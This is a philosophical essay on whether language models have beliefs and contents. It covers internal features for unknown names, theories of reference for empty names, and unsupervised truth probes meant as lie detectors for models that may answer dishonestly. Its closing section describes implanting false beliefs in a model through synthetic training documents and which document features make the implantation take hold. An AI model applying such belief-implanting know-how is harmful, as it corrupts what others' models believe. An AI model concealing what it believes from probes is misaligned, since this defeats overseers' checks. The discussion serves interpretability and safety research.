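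Belief* keeps more of the old theory than that. All four platitudes in the table carry over to it, and it leaves out only conscious experience. If experience was never part of what "belief" meant, then belief* is simply belief. *AI Wellbeing* notes that most theories of belief don't require experience, and Schwitzgebel himself gives a reason to think the difference matters little in practice. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, whose mind works differently inside but who acts and feels just as she does, only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, and we would use it far more often than "believes" or "schmelieves". The example doesn't quite support belief*, because Jordan shares Trina's experiences as well as her behaviour, but experience makes no difference when we predict where a robot will look for the pills.

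Attributing beliefs and goals to a thermostat does change what those words mean, because it drops inference and range. This would be harmless if people kept the two meanings apart, but someone who hears that an AI system has a goal will usually expect it to look for new ways to achieve it. People who infer motives from an AI agent's conduct generally have that stronger meaning in mind too. A thermostat that "wants" the room to be at 70 degrees will not light a fire when the boiler breaks. A researcher who shows only that a model has a goal in the thermostat's sense has given us no reason to expect the model to try another method when its usual one fails.

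## A language model asked about a person who does not exist

Anyone can give a language model an empty name by asking about a made-up person. Sometimes the model invents a birthplace or career, and sometimes it replies that it has no information. Researchers have found internal states that help determine which response it gives. They know a fair amount about what these states do, but much less about what they represent or whether the made-up name has any content for the model.

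### How models separate known names from unknown ones

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested the model on facts about each one. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they used sparse autoencoders to look for features (directions in the activations) that were active at the end of the name for one group and not the other. Each feature got a score

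*s* = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known)

where *f* is the fraction of names in the group for which the feature was active. A feature that was active for 90 per cent of the unknown names and 5 per cent of the known ones would score 0.85. To avoid features that worked only for films or only for songs, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Its counterpart was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

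The researchers then altered these features in the version of the model that Google had trained to chat, using 100 questions about unknown entities. To strengthen a feature with direction *d*, they added a multiple of it to the activations:

*x*(new) = *x* + α*d*

With the unknown-entity feature strengthened, the smallest model declined to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature made refusals slightly less common. To remove a feature altogether, they changed every weight matrix *W* that writes to the activations:

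*W*(new) = *W* − *Wd*ᵀ*d*

If *d* has length 1, then *dd*ᵀ = 1 and *W*(new)*d*ᵀ = *Wd*ᵀ − *Wd*ᵀ = 0, so no layer can write anything in that direction. Without the unknown-entity feature, the model refused far less often. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but made up an answer when its known-entity feature was strengthened. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

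Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. When the model recalls a fact, components called attention heads copy information from the end of the name to the place where the answer will go. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature made them attend less even to famous names.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the invented name "Michael Batkin". Without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model completed a sentence about his sport with "pickleball". In a conversation, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him. The researchers found that conversations activate a group of "can't answer" features by default, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. For "Michael Jordan", features that mark a known answer suppress the group,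 and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer when asked about Jordan, and the researchers had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

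### What the features could represent

Ferrando and colleagues found the unknown-entity feature using unknown entities from a database of real players, films, cities and songs, which is evidence against interpreting the feature as representing that a person does not exist. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often for these songs, even though the songs exist.

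A mistake by Claude provides evidence about the remaining possibilities. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the features that would have produced a refusal. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features, Claude declined to answer. The table lists three possible contents for a feature that leads to refusal and whether each would have been true.

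| Possible content | A real song released after training | Wilson Brown | A paper by Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such thing exists | False | True | False |
| This name is unfamiliar | True | True | False |
| The model can't answer the question | True | True | True |
| **Activity of the features** | More frequent | Active | Held back |

The activity fits the second row best, but it also fits the third if we count the Karpathy case as an error. This is Fodor's disjunction problem, so more measurements of the same kind will not settle which row is correct. Claude seems to have separate features for unfamiliar names and for being unable to answer, which makes the choice easier there than in Gemma. A fourth possibility is that the feature works like an instruction not to answer, which is neither true nor false.

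Some evidence also counts against treating the Gemma feature as a belief about what the model knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew each entity, the smallest model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the features shifted its answers only a little. A person who believed she had never heard of Wilson Brown would normally say so if asked.

All of these contents concern the name or the model's own abilities, and none is about Wilson Brown. We need a theory of content to find out whether anything in the model could be about him.

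### Two users with the same question

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask the same model, in the same words, which sport Michael Batkin plays. Ana has a neighbour with that name, and Ben has just made the name up. The model receives the same input in both conversations, so its activations while it reads the question are exact duplicates, unlike Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth. An externalist can still say that the activations differ in content.

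A third user, Carla, asks about the planet Vulcan. That name, like the one Ben asked about, refers to nothing, but it has been in print since the nineteenth century and appears many times in a large model's training data.

### The history of a name

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) applies causal theories of reference to language models. In one of its examples, a student named Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not be talking about anybody. Luke refers to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back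 to Peano.

A model trained on the same article might have joined that community too. Mandelkern and Linzen think the main question is whether it has, and that it doesn't matter whether the model has ever seen, touched or known anything about the things its words refer to. They leave the question open because a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does.

If the model does belong, its use of "Vulcan" goes back through histories and textbooks to the astronomers of 1860, who had no planet to name. Mandelkern and Linzen say that meaning requires reference, but they do not discuss empty names. If every word needs a referent to have a meaning, "Vulcan" would be meaningless for Le Verrier as well as for the model. They could avoid this result by adopting Sainsbury's idea that a practice of using a name can begin without a bearer. The model would then use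 "Vulcan" with the meaning that astronomers gave it, and its sentence "Vulcan does not exist" would be true.

The theory also gives a plausible answer for Ana and Ben. Ana's message connects the model with her neighbour, just as the article connected Luke with Peano. The model's reply is about her neighbour, even if it states only that the model has no record of him. Ben's message doesn't connect the model with anyone.

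Suppose the training data also contain a single web page about a tennis coach called Michael Batkin. The name then has two histories in Ana's conversation, and for Kripke the speaker's intention would determine which one counts. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, because he does not intend to use the name as the person he heard it from did. If a model has no such intentions, nothing would make its reply about Ana's neighbour rather than the coach.

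Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2025, argues that history alone is not enough even for ordinary words:

1. To explain why "water" refers to one thing and not another, we have to cite a difference between them.
2. H₂O played a part in the history of our word and XYZ did not, which explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ.
3. But oxygen was present whenever H₂O was, so it played a part in the same history.
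4. History therefore doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not oxygen.

An externalist could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure H₂O. Ostertag answers that chemists don't use the word so strictly, even at work. A chemist who wants a warm water bath and one measuring the effects of isotopes will accept different samples. We would also need to explain how ordinary speakers defer to the right uses, which is hard to do without mentioning what they believe or intend. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either is the case.

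His objection is even stronger for "Vulcan". Many real things played a part in the history of that name, including Mercury, the spot that Lescarbault reported and the two stars that Watson probably saw. Anyone who relies only on history has to explain why the name refers to none of these. The natural explanation is that astronomers were trying to name a planet inside Mercury's orbit and there wasn't one, but this relies on their intentions as well as on history.

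In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever proposed a different kind of externalism for systems that may have no intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, the proposal is that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. A file of mostly false information could still be about Peano if most of it came from him.

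This gives strange results for "Vulcan". Much of the information that astronomers associated with the name came from observations of Mercury, so Mercury might be its dominant source, which would make "Vulcan does not exist" a false statement about Mercury. Requiring the source to be a planet would not help, since Mercury is one. Cappelen and Dever can reply that their principle covers only what a system *can* denote, but they then need something further to rule Mercury out. The principle also covers only training, not names that first appear in a prompt, which seems right for Ben's question but wrong for Ana's.

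Lederman and Mahowald raise a puzzle about new names that would also arise here if the model made up a name for Batkin's coach. They distinguish the basic reference of an author's own words from the derivative reference of a copy. The coach's name would have no earlier use to derive its reference from.

### Fodor's trouble with "unicorn"

Fodor tried to define content without mentioning anyone's intentions. Cows cause people to think *cow*, but so do some horses on a dark night. He argued that horses cause the thought only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, because a horse causes it only when someone mistakes the horse for a cow. The reverse does not hold, since people could learn to recognise horses in the dark and still recognise cows. *Cow* is therefore about cows, and the thoughts caused by horses are errors.

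No unicorn has ever caused anyone to think *unicorn*. Pictures, stories and conversations about unicorns have, but the concept is not about pictures or stories. Fodor explained this by arguing that a law can connect two properties even if nothing has one of them. On his account, unicorns would cause *unicorn* thoughts if they existed, and pictures cause those thoughts only because unicorns would.

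The answer makes it harder to deal with Twin Earth. XYZ in our lakes would cause us to think *water*, and that connection doesn't seem to depend on the one between H₂O and *water*. To exclude XYZ, Fodor considered requiring that some *X* thoughts have actually been caused by Xs. Water meets this condition and XYZ, on Earth, does not, but unicorns also fail it, so he could not use it for both *water* and *unicorn*. If Kripke is right that there could not have been unicorns, the problem is worse, because there is no possible situation in which they cause anything.

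For a language model, the connection would have to run through people. If Vulcan had existed, astronomers would have observed it and written about it, and their writing would have shaped the model's state. This gives "Vulcan" a content of the right kind, provided we can say which possible planet would have been Vulcan. But Fodor's method seems to give Ben's "Michael Batkin" at most a general content, such as *someone called Michael Batkin*. If a man with that name existed, he might cause people to ask about him, but so might any other man with the same name.

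*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, by Iwan Williams, points out that the problem extends beyond unicorns, because people often write about things that are absent, past, future, possible, false or fictional. The word "coconut" in a text is therefore weak evidence that a coconut was near the writer, and any theory that relies on such correlations has to explain why the word is still about coconuts.

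### Information, selection and new names

In the 1990s Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, who would only get from one set of unfamiliar shapes to another. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about language models. They distinguish several senses of "grounding" and argue that the basic one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents.

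Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for this connection. First, the state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain. Text provides such a chain because people who live in the world wrote it. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information. They think many chatbots meet the second condition because developers train them further to give accurate answers, and states survive this training partly because they carry information about the facts. More tentatively, they think predicting text may sometimes be enough, as with a network that has to keep track of a board to predict legal moves. Cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for the connection.

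Their account offers a way to choose between the rows of the table. Gemma's developers included examples of refusals in its training because this made its answers more factual. If that training preserved the link between the unknown-entity feature and refusal because the link prevented false answers, the feature's function is to indicate that the model lacks the facts. A state that failed to do this, as in the Karpathy case, would be in error. But Ferrando and colleagues found the feature with autoencoders trained on the model before its chat training, so the refusal examples can explain how the model uses the feature but not where the feature came from. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that some contents in models may not match any human concept. The feature might represent something between "unfamiliar" and "unanswerable" that English has no exact phrase for.

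Assigning content to the state for the name itself is harder, because the model had no earlier state about Michael Batkin that could have helped it during training. Theories based on function have a standard treatment of such cases, developed mainly by the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A state can have a function that it never performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching eggs is still their function because enough of their predecessors reached one. This doesn't explain "unicorn", since no predecessor ever corresponded to a real unicorn. Millikan therefore allows new states to take their functions from the system that produces them. A honeybee's dance that indicates a new spot still has the function of sending other bees to nectar there, because the dancing system evolved to send bees to nectar at whatever spot a dance indicates. The dance still has this content if there is no nectar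 there, but it is wrong.

The same account can apply to names in a prompt. Texts often introduce new people, and a model predicts text better if it keeps track of who did what. Training may therefore have selected for a general ability to track whoever a new name refers to. The state would then have the function of tracking Ana's neighbour in her conversation, and the same kind of function in Ben's even though there is nobody to track, just as a bee's dance can send other bees to an empty field. This is close to Sainsbury's idea that a name can have a reference condition that nothing meets.

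"Vulcan" has the opposite problem, because there is plenty of relevant training. States that helped the model give true answers about Vulcan carried information about what Le Verrier proposed and what later astronomers concluded. On a strict reading of the two conditions, the model's state is therefore about an astronomical hypothesis. But that hypothesis exists, so this reading would wrongly make "Vulcan does not exist" false. To avoid that, a supporter of the account could build the content from parts that do refer, such as *planet*, *Mercury* and *the Sun*. This would treat "Vulcan" as a description, as Russell did, rather than as a simple name, and would bring back the difficulty of choosing the right description.

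### A map with a place that does not exist

Structural theories start from patterns of relations. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places are strongly connected, so relations among the cells match relations among the places. Language models contain similar matches. Iwan Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector to the activations for "China" could produce "Beijing", though this had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

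A match alone is not enough, because almost any structure matches many others. Iwan Williams requires the system to exploit the match, so that its success depends on how close the match is. What counts as success depends on the model's training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people noticed, "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer for a model trained only to predict text, but not for one trained to be accurate. By this standard, "pickleball" is an error if the model's task is to tell Ben the truth, but not if its only task is to continue the sentence plausibly.

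Structural theories handle "Vulcan" more easily than causal theories do. A map can show an island that does not exist, and the island's position relative to the real coasts determines which part of the sea the map gets wrong. If a model's states for the planets mirrored the planets' order from the Sun, a state that came before Mercury's in that order could represent a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, even with no such planet to cause it.

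However, the model might be using a different structure, such as the one a historian of astronomy would use, which also has a place for Vulcan among the things that scientists once proposed. Iwan Williams suggests testing which structure a model uses by adjusting its activations to match one or the other more closely and seeing which change improves its performance. Matching the real solar system more closely would remove Vulcan's place. If the model then gave worse answers about Le Verrier, this would be evidence that it had been using the structure of what astronomers proposed. Nobody seems to have tried this with an empty name.

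The model's state for "Michael Batkin" has hardly any structure to match. It may lie near the states for other men's names, but that fits a class of names rather than a person. Ben could add details, such as Batkin having two younger sisters, but thousands of real families fit that pattern. The theory also has trouble with Ana's neighbour, because the relations inside the model are the same in her conversation as in Ben's. Only something outside those relations could make one of the two states about a particular man.

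### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

The theories so far assume that a model's words or states could have content without the model intending anything. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions behind an expression and language models lack those intentions.

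To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she meant by "bat" depends on her intention and not on the most natural interpretation. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to be using one particular set of conventions.

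For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the intentions need not be conscious. Sita only needs separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, one of which explains her words. They argue that a model has nothing similar. Before processing text, the model splits it into tokens, which are often not meaningful units, and gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind the text is about. It learns only to predict tokens. Because it chooses tokens partly at random, it can give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita's different ways of answering would express the same belief.

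The point about vectors is weaker than it looks because, although a token starts with the same vector each time, the model goes on to represent it according to its context, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain. Later activations can therefore differ for the two kinds of bat, and that difference could explain what the model writes next. This leaves open whether the model has an intention. The features for known names are similarly sensitive, since the model treats "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Joordan" differently, but they don't show that it means to refer to anybody.

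If the argument succeeds, "Vulcan", "Mercury" and "Michael Batkin" are equally meaningless when a model outputs them, whether or not their referents exist. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the names seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, and so supply what they call ersatz meaning. Carla can read "Vulcan does not exist" as an astronomer would have meant it and learn something true. Ben invented Michael Batkin, so he can supply a meaning for "Michael Batkin plays pickleball" only by continuing his invention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is about outputs, which leaves some room for an internal state to have content, although they also deny that models store information about the things names refer to.

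### Content from a state's role

An internalist can avoid most of these difficulties by looking only at how states affect one another. On this view, the content of a name is its role in reasoning. The role of "Vulcan" in a model includes the transitions to *planet*, *closer to the Sun than Mercury* and *does not exist*. "Michael Batkin" has a more limited role. It leads to *a man's name*, activates the features for unfamiliar names and usually ends in a refusal. The two names therefore have different contents, and neither needs a referent. The state also has the same content in Ana's and Ben's conversations, which fits the model's identical behavior in both.

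On this reading, the internalist must say which roles count. If all of them do, the content of a model's "Vulcan" changes whenever further training teaches the model another fact about Le Verrier. Two models would almost never give "Vulcan" the same content, since one might connect it with *Star Trek* more strongly than the other does. Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this objection to role theories of human concepts, and it is at least as serious for models that differ in size, data and design.

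The alternative is to count only some roles as essential. For "Vulcan", these might be *planet* and *inside Mercury's orbit*. But Le Verrier first considered a ring of small bodies, so he only later came to believe in *one planet*, and it was perhaps not part of what he was looking for. W. V. Quine doubted that there is any principled line between what a word means and what people merely believe about the thing. An internalist could instead say that two models have roughly the same concept if enough of its role is the same, but somebody would still have to decide how much is enough and which differences matter most.

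Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguish known from unknown names and have comparable roles in two sizes of Gemma and in Llama 3.1, although the features are directions in different activation spaces. The models share a content if we describe the role broadly, as *active for unfamiliar names and a cause of refusal*, but not if we include the strength of the effect, which was weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. The broad description is more useful for comparing models, but that convenience doesn't show that the broad role is the content.

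Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different objection, using the word "and", which seems the best case for a role theory because it refers to nothing. Its role is that "A and B" follows from A and B together, and that A and B each follow from "A and B". An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but the values may stand for voltages, lights or nothing in particular. This structure is the role of "and" only if A and B are already things that can be true or false. Similarly, the connections between a state for "Vulcan" and states for "planet" and "Mercury" give it astronomical content only if those other states are about planets and Mercury.

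An internalist can reply that the roles of all the states fix their contents together, as Lewis's method defines several terms at once. But Lewis's method relies on other words that people already understand, and no state in a model comes with its meaning already settled. If "planet" and "Mercury" get their content from the model's training on texts about real planets, then the content of "Vulcan" also depends partly on the outside world, even though Vulcan does not exist. The same holds for the thin role of "Michael Batkin", which includes *a man's name* only if some state in the model is already about men or names.

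## A probe for what a language model believes

The features behind a refusal concern names, and nobody can believe or disbelieve a name. Other researchers have looked for a state that marks whole statements as true or false. If a language model has such a state, researchers could use it to find out what the model believes, even when its answers are wrong or dishonest. The statements in these experiments are about cats, companies and films, which plainly exist, but the model may have no beliefs about them.

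Training a linear probe normally requires labelled examples, and researchers can label a statement only if they know whether it is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

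1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the last word.
4. Fit a probe that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. Choose the weights that make *L* as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

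*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises any probe that doesn't bring one of the numbers close to 0. To get an answer, the researcher averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and reads anything above 0.5 as "yes". The table shows four possible probes and their results for "Are cats mammals?".

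| Probe | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | *L* | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | None |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 | None |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | No |

Probe D has the lowest *L* and gives the wrong answer. The formula doesn't depend on the right answer, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues knew this, and in their tests they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 per cent.

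Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on some of the test data, the probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. They also tried putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

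Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models' answers. The unusual format may therefore have caused the drop, rather than the falsehoods, which makes the result weaker evidence than it first appears that a model can know the right answer while giving a wrong one. They argued more broadly that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features of a model are likely to satisfy. Later work has mostly disputed this claim.

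### Negations, bananas and Alice

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using simple statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low *L*, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. In the model's last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which step 3 should have prevented.

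Probes trained with labels also failed on negations. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes on thousands of statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. When tested on scientific facts, a subject not included in their training, these probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. On negations of those facts they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18 per cent. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

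Better training data can fix this particular fault, and some later probes that trained on both kinds of statement cope well with negation. The fault in contrast-consistent search is more general. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the formula perfectly. Let *h* be such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It might be 1 for every question that mentions an animal. Now take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*:

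*L* = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0 + 0 = 0

The first term is 0 because *h* − *h* = 0, and the second is 0 because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. No probe can do better, and this one outputs "yes" exactly when *h* = 1.

A second theorem shows that no probe is safe from this. Take any probe, and wherever its answer differs from *h*, replace *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The probe now gives *h*'s answer to every question, and its loss is the same as before. (This uses a corrected version of *L*, in which exchanging true and false makes no difference.)

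Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs show these rival probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can also only pick up features that the activations encode in a simple way. Training could still tend to find truth in practice, so they ran experiments to test this.

In one experiment, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of the probes found by contrast-consistent search fell to 50 per cent on the reviews. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, the probe distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Probes trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model's internal states contained the information about the reviews, but the difference between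 the two words was more prominent.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion of each review, which was again random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the real sentiment of the review. In another experiment, Alice classified texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. This time the prompt did not state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, though they were mostly right about everything else.

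*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers an explanation that fits all of this. In its account, step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording, and the probe then finds the next most prominent one. That difference may be knowledge, but the method doesn't ensure that it is.

### What a truth direction could stand for

Even if a probe got every test question right, that would not tell us whether the direction it found represents what is true, what people widely say, or what a particular speaker would say. For example, if Alice is right about everything except companies, test questions about other subjects can't distinguish what is true from what Alice would say.

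| Statement | Is it true? | Do people widely say it? | Would Alice say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | No | Yes | No |
| 48,217 + 6,395 = 54,612. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toyota is a company. | Yes | Yes | No |

The statement about Paris doesn't help us choose between the three contents, and neither do most statements in the usual datasets. But if the probe gives a high number for the statement about the Great Wall, the direction probably doesn't stand for truth. A low number for the statement about Toyota would suggest that it stands for Alice's opinions.

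The same approach can test another explanation of the film-review experiment. Alice's opinion and the answer at the end of the prompt each contained the word "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether these words matched, rather than tracking her opinion. Prompts in which Alice "loved" or "hated" the film would help decide between these explanations.

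Some tests don't require anyone to know the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. If a direction stands for truth, the probe's numbers for "even" and "odd" should add up to about 1. If it stands for "true and easy to verify online", as Levinstein and Herrmann suggest it might, both numbers should be close to 0.

But no set of labeled statements will separate truth from the opinions of a sufficiently well-informed and consistent speaker. Suppose Vera accepts everything researchers have managed to check, has perfectly consistent opinions, and is certain that string theory is correct. "What Vera would say" then agrees with "what is true" on every statement that anyone can label. It also passes the test with the stars, because her opinions obey the laws of probability. The two could differ only on string theory and other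 open questions, for which researchers have no labels.

Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist, because a simulated person's beliefs would satisfy any further consistency condition that a new method added. They also doubt Burns's suggestion that only a few features in a model would resemble truth, so that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from keeping track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

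Theories of content help in some of these cases. If a state's content depends on what training selected it for, the Great Wall example is hard to settle for a model trained only to predict text, because people's mistakes help it predict text as much as their knowledge does. Further training on accurate answers would favour truth, at least where the trainers could check them. An internalist would look instead at what follows from the state, such as whether the model goes on to write that astronauts on the Moon photographed the wall. But a model that was only reporting what people say might write the same thing.

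The opinions would be Vera's if altering the state changed only what the model wrote in her voice. If altering it changed everything the model did, whoever it was writing as, there would be little reason left to attribute the opinions to Vera rather than to the model.

### Four standards for a belief

For a state to count as belief-like, Herrmann and Levinstein later set four standards, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

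- Accuracy. What the probe reads off should be mostly true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well.
- Coherence. The readings should be consistent with one another, and should cover combinations of statements as well as single ones. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
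- Uniformity. The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use. The model should draw on the state, in the way that people draw on beliefs, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate, rather than reasonable given its evidence, because accuracy is easier to test. Philosophers might prefer the second requirement, since a model trained on false text could reasonably believe falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein compare their requirement with Donald Davidson's principle of charity, on which we can't begin to interpret a stranger unless we assume that most of what she believes is true. This assumption applies first to obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than to subjects like monetary policy.

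A probe's coherence is easy to test without knowing which statements are true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests it by putting an affirmed or negated premise before a statement and comparing the probe's readings. The evidence on uniformity is less encouraging, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

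To test whether a model uses an internal state, a researcher has to change that state and see whether the model's output changes. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. The researcher then shifts its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test. They altered activations and checked whether the model still labelled statements correctly as true or false. The umbrella example is a better test of belief, because changing a state that only controlled the model's use of the word "true" would not change its recommendation.

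Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that a state meeting the standards could "fruitfully" play the role of belief. This modesty is right for uniformity, which they include mainly because it is useful to researchers. They accept that a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. The other standards are closer to a description of belief itself, and they resemble the platitudes in Lewis's method. If beliefs are whatever plays the role those platitudes describe, a state that met the standards across many tasks would be a belief, not just a useful stand-in. But to show that a state did so, researchers would need much broader tests of use than those of Marks and Tegmark, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought nobody had them.

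The standards also don't settle what the belief is. A state that represents what Vera would say could meet the first three, so only use could count against it. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at the time. He suggests that a network's weights encode the first kind and its activations the second. If so, a probe of activations can detect at most a judgement that the model is making about the statement in front of it. Burns and colleagues noted that the model might not be evaluating the statement at all. The fitting procedure would still produce a direction even though there was no judgement to find, which is a reason to try the same probe on a network with random weights.

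### False facts that researchers implant

A probe for belief would be easier to test if researchers already knew what the model believed. One approach is to give the model a false belief. Researchers describe a world in which some false claim is true, have a language model generate many documents set in that world, and continue training the target model on them. If the documents all place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a probe then marks "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true, the probe's direction may represent what the model believes or what its training documents say, but it can't simply represent what is true.

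*Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply language models believe implanted facts, examined which features of the documents matter. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world in places, mentioned the false claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of a machine author, such as "[Name Here]" in place of a name. They then had Claude revise the documents to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the invented world and stating the claim more directly both helped a great deal. Making them more realistic helped much less.

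The model also learned the false claim about equally well whether the documents attributed it to famous people and institutions, attributed it to plausible invented ones, or gave no sign of who was speaking. Most people, by contrast, would rightly give more weight to a claim from a famous university than to the same claim on an unsigned page. One of the platitudes about belief is that it responds to good evidence, and a state that responds mainly to repetition and consistency only partly satisfies that platitude.

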